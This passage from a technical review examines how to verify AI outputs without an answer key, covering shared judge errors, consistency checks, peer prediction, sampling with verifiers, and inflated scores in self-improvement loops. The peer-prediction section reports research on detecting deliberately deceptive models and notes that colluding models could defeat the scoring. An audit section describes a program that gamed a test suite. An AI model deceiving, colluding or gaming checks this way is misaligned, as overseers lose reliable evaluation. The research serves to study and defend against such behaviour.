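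It may also help that the jurors solved the problem instead of grading someone else's solution. In Iyengar's data, wrong answers to MATH-500 problems often convinced most of the judges who read them, while Liu's jurors rarely arrived at the same wrong answer on their own. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different models. But when Liu had a single model grade the 12 candidates, this did no better than choosing the most common candidate on six of the seven test sets, and was only 0.1 points ahead on the seventh.

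Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real drop in correlation may not achieve much. If two models each accept a share *e* of false claims, the share they both accept is

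*e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*).

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering the error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found that lowering the correlation had a similarly small effect in practice. They used simple classifiers called probes to read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, they didn't fall. A more accurate second model is often a better choice than one that differs more from the first.

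### Consistency checks

One can also check whether a single model's answers are consistent with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this in 2023 for AI systems whose answers people can't grade. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a candidate will win an election and a 70% chance that someone else will, we know before the election that at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten checks for contradictions between a model's forecasts. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Another requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of both. They measure the size of a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and count a check as failed when the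 contradiction is at least as large as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposites more than half the time.

A failed check proves that at least one forecast is wrong but doesn't show which one. Passing proves much less, because a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, and one who invents a complete future and is certain of it could pass all ten.

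Consistency can still be a useful indicator of accuracy. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.69 and 0.92 for the check on A and B above. For the check on opposites, it ranged from −0.36 to 0.67, depending on the questions and the measure. The first check is one of the three that a forecaster fails by always answering 50%, which may be why it is more informative. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

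Consistency becomes a less reliable indicator of accuracy when a system optimises for it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it used for the adjustment, but its accuracy and its consistency on other checks didn't reliably improve.

Gorbett and colleagues apply the same idea to two models. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, and ask both models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they must have shared an error, so counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error without an answer key. The method misses cases where both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", because all four answers are wrong but the models agree and neither contradicts itself.

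Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the check shows that the error rate is at least 6% but misses the other four errors. No analysis of the same verdicts can raise that minimum without assuming which claims are true, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a pair would leave the verdicts unchanged.

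The check can miss a large share of errors. In tests on three datasets, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but the check could certify only 2% to 11% as false. It is least useful for models that have learned to avoid contradictions, because almost all of their remaining errors are consistent.

### Peer prediction

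A model might give a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one, for instance because training has rewarded it for pleasing a judge. Peer prediction is a scoring method that rewards honest answers, again without an answer key. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it from research on surveys and crowdsourcing.

Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely model B is to give the answer it gave, first without seeing model A's answer and then after seeing it. Model A's score is

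ln Pr(B's answer | A's answer) − ln Pr(B's answer).

If A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 40% to 80%, A scores ln 2, or 0.69. An answer that doesn't change the estimate scores zero, and a misleading one scores below zero. Every model serves in each role, and A's scores are averaged over the other models. The expert gets a log score for its own estimates, so it scores best by reporting them honestly.

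Informed answers can help predict other answers, including mistaken ones. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who got it wrong usually can't guess the correct solution.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same expectations about one another's answers, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that a model cannot raise its expected reward by misreporting its answer while the others are honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward on average. A second theorem gives an approximate version for models with different expectations, provided there are enough models and experts.

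Neither theorem shows that the answers are true. If every model's best estimate is that 61 is larger than 72, the honest answer is wrong. The theorems also don't cover collusion. If all the models swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert expected this, each answer would predict the others exactly as well as before, and the scores wouldn't change.

The experiments suggest that the method can detect deliberate deception. Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet training on its scores worked better than training on grades from a conventional judge with 7 billion parameters. In a separate test, such judges did worse than random guessing at recognising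 deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the expert.

In the training experiment, however, four copies of Llama answered each question, and only one was told to deceive. A false answer was therefore usually in the minority and had little in common with the other answers. The experiment doesn't test what happens when most of the models make the same honest mistake.

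## Drawing many candidates and keeping those that pass

A model that solves a problem once in 50 tries on average will probably solve it at least once in 200. If each candidate is good with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *N* candidates is good, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With *p* = 0.02 and *N* = 200, coverage is 98%. If a verifier could pick out the good candidate, a weak model with plenty of computing power would be enough, and nobody would need to know the answer in advance. Whether this works depends mostly on how often the verifier accepts bad work.

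### The success formula

Suppose a system draws *N* candidates for one task, runs each through a verifier, and submits one chosen at random from those that pass. If none passes, it submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate is good, τ the verifier's true-positive rate, and *f* its false-positive rate. A candidate is good and accepted with probability *a* = τ*p*. It is bad and accepted with probability *f*(1 − *p*), so the probability of acceptance is *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*).

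At least one of the *N* candidates passes with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and a candidate that has passed is good with probability *a*/*s*. Multiplying the two gives

success = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>).

Iyengar proves this formula and extends it to several generators. As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the probability of success approaches *a*/*s*, the precision ceiling. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that something passes, but it doesn't make a passing candidate more likely to be correct.

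For a verifier with τ = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Candidates | Coverage, *p* = 0.2 | Success, *p* = 0.2 | Coverage, *p* = 0.02 | Success, *p* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% | 8% | 6% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 28% | 13% |
| 64 | 100% | 69% | 73% | 16% |
| 256 | 100% | 69% | 99% | 16% |

On the harder task, 256 candidates almost always include a good one, but the system still submits a bad one about five times in six. False positives matter much less at small budgets. Iyengar shows that success is at most *N* × *f* below what the same verifier would achieve with no false positives.

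False negatives do less damage. If *f* is zero, the ceiling is 100% for any τ above zero, and a low τ only means drawing more candidates. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) gives the average number of draws until one passes as 1/*s*. It also shows that for a given acceptance rate, the shortfall from perfect success shrinks linearly as the Youden index, *J*, rises. But as the first section showed, *J* alone doesn't determine precision. A verifier with τ = 0.8 and *f* = 0 has the same *J* (0.8) as the one in the table above, but its ceiling at *p* = 0.02 is 100% instead of 16%. It takes about 63 draws on average, compared with 9.

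*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of a test suite for software that coding agents had rebuilt. The audit found 28 defects, of which 24 caused the suite to reject good work and two caused it to accept bad work. One of those two allowed a 134-line program to get full marks on a fluid-dynamics task without simulating anything. The program evaluated formulas printed in the task's specification and set an error measure to zero. Drawing more candidates from a model would make it more likely that one of them exploited such a gap.

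### When the check is a game of chance

Now suppose the check is a real trial, which a good candidate passes 90% of the time and a bad one 10%. A bad candidate that passes by luck is a false positive, even though nobody misread the result. The same formula applies, so if 2% of candidates are good (*p* = 0.02), only 16% of those that pass one trial are good.

Luck of this kind is easy to remove, because a second trial gives a new outcome. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) states that each independent check a candidate passes multiplies its odds of being good by τ/*f*. Here the odds start at 1 to 49, and each pass multiplies them by 9.

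| Passes required | Odds of being good | Precision ceiling | Average candidates tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 49 | 16% | 9 |
| 2 | 81 to 49 | 62% | 38 |
| 3 | 729 to 49 | 94% | 64 |

A second check that repeats the first one's errors leaves the ceiling at 16%. Partly repeated errors are nearly as bad. Suppose that 5% of bad candidates pass every time, perhaps because they exploit a flaw in how the trial measures success, and the rest pass by luck often enough to bring the overall pass rate for bad candidates to 10%. Requiring two passes then raises the ceiling only to 24%. Requiring three lowers it to 23%, because almost all the remaining bad candidates pass every time, while good ones still fail one trial in ten.

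According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), repeated independent checks of one candidate strengthen the verifier, while drawing new candidates only extends the search, so drawing a new candidate can't substitute for checking the old one again.

When a single trial is weak evidence, counting successes makes more sense than requiring an unbroken run. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (2026) bounds the probability that a majority of *r* independent trials gives the wrong verdict by e<sup>−2*r*γ²</sup>, where γ is the distance between the candidate's true success rate and one half. If the rates are 90% and 10%, as above, 15 trials are enough to keep the error below 1%, but for rates of 60% and 40% the bound requires about 230.

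Many real decisions are harder still. Suppose that one drug candidate in 50 cures 60% of patients and the others cure 50%. Testing each on 400 patients and accepting those that cure at least 57% would pass about 89% of the good drugs and 0.26% of the rest, so about 88% of the accepted drugs would be good. Vetting therefore works here in principle, but finding one drug that passes would take about 49 candidates and ground truth from about 20,000 patients.

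### Weak models and weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured the ceiling on short Python programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024; presented at ICLR 2026). HumanEval and a similar set, MBPP, have only a few unit tests per task, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones as ground truth.

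They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. One weak model, Command Light, needed 1,000 per task because so few of its programs passed. After they removed tasks whose two sets of tests conflicted or whose reference solutions were faulty, 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 321 MBPP+ tasks remained. For each model, they compared its single-attempt accuracy with the accuracy of its programs that passed the original tests. The second figure is the precision ceiling, the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited attempts.

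Weaker models had lower ceilings, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families. For some models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of samples would let them match that accuracy with the same tests.

The errors were often mundane. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program by the model CodeGen-6B returned them but cut off everything after the decimal point, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on empty inputs or were too slow on large ones. The pattern was strongest on tasks with poor tests, where fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were right. Such tasks made up 70 of the 150 in HumanEval+ and 128 of the 321 in MBPP+. Incorrect programs that passed were also less likely to follow instructions about naming, comments and line length.

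Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models have a higher false-positive rate, by which they mean the share of *passing* programs that are wrong (one minus precision). The share of *wrong* programs that pass, *f*, is higher for stronger models. Using the same team's HumanEval data, Iyengar found that *f* rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, one of the weakest models, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models probably make subtler mistakes, so simple tests miss more of them.

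Both findings can be true because precision also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a weak model solves 10% of tasks and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model solves 85% and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If all the right programs pass, precision is 88% for the weak model and 95% for the strong one. The weak model has lower precision because it writes far more wrong programs, even though a smaller share of them pass. This effect alone could explain much of the gap in precision, though weaker models may also have less true understanding of the tasks, as Stroebl and colleagues speculate.

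Adjusting the threshold can help when the verifier gives a score, but a pass/fail test suite has no threshold to adjust. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers from a large and a small Llama model on MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine did.

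### Why the best number of samples can be small

Extra samples never do harm under the success formula, because it counts a bad program as no worse than no program. In practice, a hidden bug can be far worse than an unfinished task. Stroebl and colleagues therefore awarded one point for a correct program, deducted between zero and eight points for a wrong one that passed, and gave nothing if no program passed. With a deduction of four points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough deduction, the best limit was zero.

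A pass on a later attempt is less trustworthy than a pass on the first, even though each attempt is a fresh draw from the same model. The model quickly produces a passing program for easy tasks, so the tasks that remain after several attempts are mostly hard ones, where a passing program is more often wrong. If every task were equally hard, a pass on the fiftieth attempt would be as trustworthy as one on the first.

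The paper includes a simple model of this process for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of wrong ones. Those numbers imply the following:

| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Share of passing programs that are right |
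|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 42% |
| Fourth | Nearly 100% | 38% |

If a wrong program does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, an attempt is worthwhile only when the share in the last column exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%, so the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80%, and only the first attempt is worthwhile.

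The exact numbers don't generalise well. For Llama 3.1 70B, precision fell sharply with more attempts. For the Code Llama and Command models it fell much more gradually, so when errors did little harm, their best number of attempts was often much higher. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. The models they tested are also old, and many of the hard tasks could be easy for a stronger model.

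The same problem arises in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-marked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted, and the share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts a problem had needed. Language-model judges underestimated this share. A low pass rate is a warning sign because, by the success formula, a share *f*(1 − *p*)/*s* of all passes are wrong. If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers and only 2% of a model's attempts pass, about half of those passes are wrong.

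### Coverage without selection

Much of the optimism about repeated sampling came from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, kept rising as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one sample and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Automatic checks can pick out a correct sample to use. Without them, the results of selecting samples by majority vote or reward model stopped improving after several hundred samples.

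The gap in the last section between 98% coverage and 43% accuracy from majority voting comes from the same project's data, which contain 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. On average, a single sample is correct 27% of the time. Iyengar calculates that ten samples cover 61% of the problems, rather than the 96% they would cover if all the problems were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

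Majority voting stops improving once more samples no longer change each problem's most common answer. According to *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), weighting each vote by a reward model's score makes accuracy level off at a higher point if the reward model gives right answers higher scores than wrong ones on average.

As with the Colombian law questions, high coverage is weak evidence of knowledge, because ten thousand samples are nearly certain to include any answer that the model gives once in 1,000 tries. Such rare answers are also very hard to pick out. For a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers, these are the highest false-positive rates that would still reach a given precision:

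| Solve rate, *p* | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.02 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.09% | 0.01% |

A proof checker can meet the requirement in the last row, at least for the formal statement it checks. The language-model verifier from the first section, which accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, doesn't meet the requirement in any row.

One response is to use the verifier earlier, while the model is still writing. In verifier-guided search, the system scores partial solutions and continues only the most promising. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this method with plain sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MATH. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. On GSM8K, search using a verifier trained to judge individual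 steps was over 20 percentage points ahead with one finished solution per problem. It was behind with 16 solutions, and about 5 points behind with 32. On MATH, it ended up nearly 30 points behind.

False negatives are especially harmful in this kind of search because the system can't return to a partial solution it has discarded. With a second verifier, which predicts whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer, Yu and colleagues found that in 77% to 89% of failures, the search had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have succeeded. The deficit also grew from 3 points on the easiest MATH problems to 24 on the hardest, where guidance would be most useful.

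### Rejection sampling and best-of-N

Many verifiers return a score instead of a verdict. Two common methods use this score to choose a candidate. Rejection sampling draws candidates one at a time until one scores above a threshold, while best-of-*N* draws a fixed number and submits the one with the highest score. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how accurate each method is when the scores are imperfect.

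The analysis uses the ROC curve, which plots a verifier's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate as the threshold changes. A very lenient threshold accepts everything, so both rates are 100%. Tightening the threshold lowers both, and with a good verifier the false-positive rate falls faster.

For the same average number of samples, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-*N*, provided the ROC curve is concave, meaning that each further loosening of the threshold lets in more wrong answers per right answer. For example, suppose the verifier is perfect and each draw has a 20% chance of being right. Rejection sampling needs five draws on average and always ends with a right answer. Best-of-5 also uses five draws, but it finds a right answer only 67% of the time, because it keeps drawing after an early success and gives up after five failures. The practical advantages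 of best-of-*N* are that its number of draws is fixed and they can all run at once.

With unlimited samples, the two methods reach the same limit. If *m* is the slope of the ROC curve at its strictest end, the limit is

*mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*).

This limit is the precision ceiling with the slope *m* in place of τ/*f*. At a solve rate of 2%, a slope of 9 limits precision to 16%, as before, and a limit of 90% requires a slope of about 450. If some threshold accepts a few right answers and no wrong ones, the limit is 100%.

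Performance with few samples depends on the lenient end of the ROC curve and performance with many on the strict end, so neither predicts the other. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a small verifier (Qwen3-4B) and a larger one (Qwen3-32B) gave equal accuracy with few samples but clearly different accuracy with more. Their formulas predicted accuracy on individual questions very closely, but the match is partly due to their using the same 1,000 responses to estimate each ROC curve and to simulate the two methods.

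Selecting by score can even make results worse as *N* grows. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but gets the highest possible score because of a flaw in the verifier, and no right answer scores as high. Best-of-10 would submit such an answer 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always. A test with ten samples would rarely reveal this. Dorner and colleagues prove that more samples can lower the accuracy of best-of-*N* only if the ROC curve isn't concave, which it isn't in this example.

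Whether to submit the top scorer or any candidate that passes is therefore an empirical question. Iyengar tested a score called Weaver, which combines many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, submitting the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for an answer that judges had accepted. On GPQA, the top scorer was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than relying on a single call to one judge (46% to 49%). (The winner's score also tends to overstate its quality, a problem for any system that builds on its own winners.)

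### Planning from a labelled pilot

Someone with a fixed budget has to decide which models to sample, how many candidates to draw and how much to spend on checking them. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, makes these choices using a pilot set of tasks, typically with 8 to 64 samples each. Every sample is labelled right or wrong and run through the verifier. From these results, SPLIT estimates how difficulty varies between tasks, how often different models fail on the same tasks, and how often the verifier errs. It then uses the success formula to predict the result of every available plan and picks the one with the best prediction.

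Iyengar calibrated the method on half of each set of tasks and tested it on the other half. This table compares how far the method's plans fell short of the best plan in hindsight with the loss from one fixed rule.

| Tasks and verifier | SPLIT, points lost | Fixed rule | Rule, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | Use the strongest model | 12.35 |
| CodeContests, real tests | 0.62 | Use the strongest model | 0.94 |
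| MATH-500, language-model judges | 0.06 | One judge call per answer | 0.10 |
| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | One judge call per answer | 2.58 |
| SWE-bench Verified, scored patches | 0.33 | Accept scores of at least 0.5 | 2.62 |

Each rule works in some settings and fails in others. Using the strongest model failed on MATH because the smallest budgets didn't cover even one of its samples. With a budget of four units, SPLIT drew three samples from a smaller model and solved 36% of the problems. On SWE-bench Verified, filtering a single patch with the 0.5 threshold cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there was nothing to replace them. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

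Shared failures also matter when choosing which models to combine. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B mostly fail on the same MATH problems. Mixing them would have added 5 points if their failures were independent, but it added 1.6. SPLIT predicted a gain of 2.4.

The method is better at choosing plans than at predicting their results. On CodeContests, the largest error in its predictions averaged between 3.2 and 8.5 points, depending on the budget. The plans it chose still scored only 0.2 to 1.2 points below the best plan, because most of the error affected every plan equally. For top-score selection on SWE-bench, a simple power law predicted success more accurately than the method did.

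Another decision is how to divide attempts between tasks. If each attempt at a task independently passes with probability *p*, then after *k* attempts, one more adds *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> to the chance of at least one pass. This gain is highest when *p* is 1/(*k* + 1), so tasks that are nearly hopeless at the available budget should get few attempts or none, even though they are the hardest. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) found that the best published rule favouring harder tasks captured at most 13% of the possible gain on sets of problems that the model mostly failed.

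Doing better requires some idea of which tasks are solvable. When Bae used a related model's past results on the same problems as a guide, the share solved on the hardest set rose from 14% to 27%. The gain remained when the verifier rejected 20% of right answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones.

### When vetting is enough

Sampling and vetting can extend a small amount of ground truth to many new tasks, but they still need some. They work when the generator produces good work at a reasonable rate and the verifier's false-positive rate is far below that rate. If the false-positive rate is too high, further checks can lower it, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. All of these rates have to hold for the generator and the tasks at hand.

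The verifier's verdicts alone can't show how many of the passing candidates are good. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of good work, and 11.6% of candidates pass. It might be that only 2% of candidates are good and the verifier accepts 10% of bad work, in which case 84% of passes are mistakes. Or about 13% of candidates might be good and the verifier might never accept bad work, in which case no passes are mistakes. Drawing more candidates would confirm the 11.6% pass rate but wouldn't show which case is true.

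A fresh, independent trial of the accepted candidates would distinguish the two cases, since 22% would pass again in the first and 90% in the second. But if the second check repeats the first one's errors, almost all the candidates pass again in both cases. To find out whether the second check is independent or repeats those errors, somebody needs to establish the true quality of some of the work.

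Labeling accepted candidates is usually the most efficient check, because the precision among them sets the ceiling. In the first case, labeling 100 accepted candidates would estimate the 16% precision to within about 7 percentage points. Measuring a very low false-positive rate directly takes much more work. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2% would require running about 1,500 known-bad candidates through the verifier and seeing none accepted.

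A pilot may need more labels than expected. SPLIT's usual pilot on MATH has 32 samples on each of 64 problems, or 2,048 labels. An answer key supplies these, but experts would have to produce them for business plans or research proposals. The pilot also has to resemble what comes later. When Iyengar tried to predict the coverage of a pool of software agents from a few of its oldest members, every forecasting method greatly underestimated it because the later agents were much stronger.

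A larger search is also more likely to find rare flaws. A random sample of 100 candidates would miss the one-in-1,000 flaw described above nine times out of ten, but best-of-10,000 would find it almost every time. The labelled sample should therefore include the candidates that the search selects when it draws its full number of candidates.

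## Keep-if-better loops and scores inflated by selection

Many AI systems now improve a prompt, a program or a training recipe by repeatedly building on the best version so far. The usual loop has four steps:

1. Propose several changes to the incumbent. A language model typically writes them after reading some of the incumbent's failures.
2. Score each changed version on a selection set, usually the same tasks every time.
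3. If the best one beats the incumbent's score, make it the new incumbent. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat.

The incumbent's recorded score can only rise or stay level, because the loop never accepts a lower one. A rising score is therefore poor evidence of improvement. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calculates what happens when no proposal is any better than the starting version. If the loop considers one proposal at a time and the scores differ only by independent luck, the first proposal has a 1/2 chance of setting a new record, the second has a 1/3 chance, and so on. On average, the loop accepts 2.9 of 25 proposals, 4.2 of 99, or 6.5 of 1,000. After 99 proposals, the reported gain averages 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, although the expected real gain is zero.

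### The winner's curse

Selection favours luck as well as quality, so the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is also called the winner's curse.

Suppose a model rewrites a prompt four times, and all four versions are equally good. Each version gets a few tasks right that the others get wrong, which adds noise to its score with a variance of 0.05 per task. On 16 tasks, the standard deviation of this noise is √(0.05/16), or 5.6 percentage points. The highest of four independent normal draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring version appears on average 5.8 points better than the average of the four. On 256 tasks, it appears 1.4 points better.

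If the rewrites differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Let *s* be the standard deviation of their true quality and *e* the standard deviation of the noise specific to each. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of σ = √(*s*² + *e*²). With *K* candidates, the winner's measured lead over their average is σκ<sub>*K*</sub>, where κ<sub>*K*</sub> is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws (1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16). A share *h*² = *s*²/σ² of that lead is real, and the rest is luck:

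winner's curse = (1 − *h*²) × σ × κ<sub>*K*</sub>.

If *s* is 5 points, the best of four rewrites leads by 7.7 points on 16 tasks, but only 3.4 of those are real. On 256 tasks it leads by 5.3 points, of which 5.0 are real.

Accepting only apparent improvements adds a further bias. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise. It will still look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the loop accepts it and records an average gain of half a standard deviation.

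### Most proposals do harm

For *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks. In TREC, the models sort questions into 50 types. In Banking77, they sort bank customers' messages into 77 types, and in GSM8K they solve school mathematics problems. The loops started from one-sentence instructions such as "Classify the question." In each generation, the model saw its current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every new version on 600 held-out problems.

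On TREC, at least three-quarters of the first rewrites were better than the one-sentence original. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. These figures changed little when a larger model wrote the rewrites.

The winner's curse was about as large as the formula implies. With 16 tasks, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the other rewrites was real. Across all the selection set sizes tried, the formula's estimate of this share was off by an average of 6 percentage points. This tests the formula's shape more than its ability to predict, because its inputs came from the same runs.

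### The pre-registered study

Hu and Tang then wrote down five hypotheses and ran 336 new loops. This time the failures shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives the results after 20 generations for loops that accepted any measured gain, a rule called greedy acceptance. Inflation is the final version's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

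| Model and task | Real gain, 16 tasks | Inflation, 16 tasks | Real gain, 256 tasks | Inflation, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Scores were inflated by 13 to 20 points when the loops used 16 tasks and by 1 to 5 points when they used 256. In the Banking77 loops with 16 tasks, the score rose by 12.5 points while actual accuracy fell slightly. Using 256 tasks produced clearly better final instructions on TREC, but not on the other datasets.

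The loops still accepted harmful changes with the larger set. Across the four settings, 28% of the 69 changes accepted with 16 tasks lowered held-out accuracy, compared with 33% of the 150 accepted with 256 tasks. But only 11% of the changes accepted with the larger set lowered accuracy by 1.8 points or more, compared with 19% with the smaller set. The held-out measurements have an error of 1.5 to 2 points, so some of the smaller losses may not be real. The main benefit of the larger set seems to be that the loops accepted many more good changes.

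### When the incumbent was lucky

An incumbent that scored well by luck keeps its inflated score, which makes later changes harder to accept. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. If the incumbent's score is 7 points too high, a rewrite that is really 5 points better will look 2 points worse, unless the same tasks happen to inflate the rewrite's score too.

With 16 tasks, the incumbent's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points more than the original instruction's in the first three generations, and by 13.6 points more in the second half of the run. Acceptances also became rare as the runs went on. In runs where every rewrite had a held-out score, the share of rewrites that appeared to beat the incumbent fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20, while the share that beat it on the held-out set fell only from 50% to 16%.

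Most of the late improvements that these loops seem to have missed were smaller than the measurement error. The share of rewrites with a held-out gain above 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%, about as fast as the share that appeared to improve. So lock-in may have done these loops very little harm.

Keeping the old scores may even have helped. A loop that does so accepts only 4 of 99 useless proposals, because each new one has to beat the luckiest score so far. If it rescored both versions on fresh tasks for each comparison, it would accept about half of them. Hu and Tang tried fresh tasks in one setting with three runs. The loop accepted twice as many changes, a larger share of them were harmful, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs are not much evidence, but fresh tasks alone probably don't solve the problem when most proposals do harm.

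### Stricter acceptance rules

An obvious remedy is to require stronger evidence before accepting a change, as the AutoScientists rule does with its reruns. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a paired test that works like a series of bets, one for each task that exactly one of the two versions gets right. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the candidate each time. If the candidate is the version that got the task right, it wins the bet and the wealth is multiplied by 1.5. Otherwise the wealth is halved. The loop accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

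If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds no matter when the test stops, so the test can end early if the result is clear.

Shawn tested the rule on prompts for small Qwen2.5 models, using 40 tasks for selection and 120 others to audit each decision. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was a large, known improvement. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement in the audit. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. In another experiment, no large gain was available and the model's answers were random samples. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were useless or harmful, while PACE made fewer than one.

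The pre-registered study by Hu and Tang is much less encouraging about strict rules. They compared three with greedy acceptance over whole runs, using 16 tasks:

- McNemar's test at the 5% level gave up 7.4 and 12.3 points of the final gain on TREC with the small and large models.
- Choosing the winner on half the tasks and accepting it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average (standard error 1.2).
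- A Bayesian threshold, calibrated on earlier runs of the same model and task, ended 2.1 points below (standard error 1.1).

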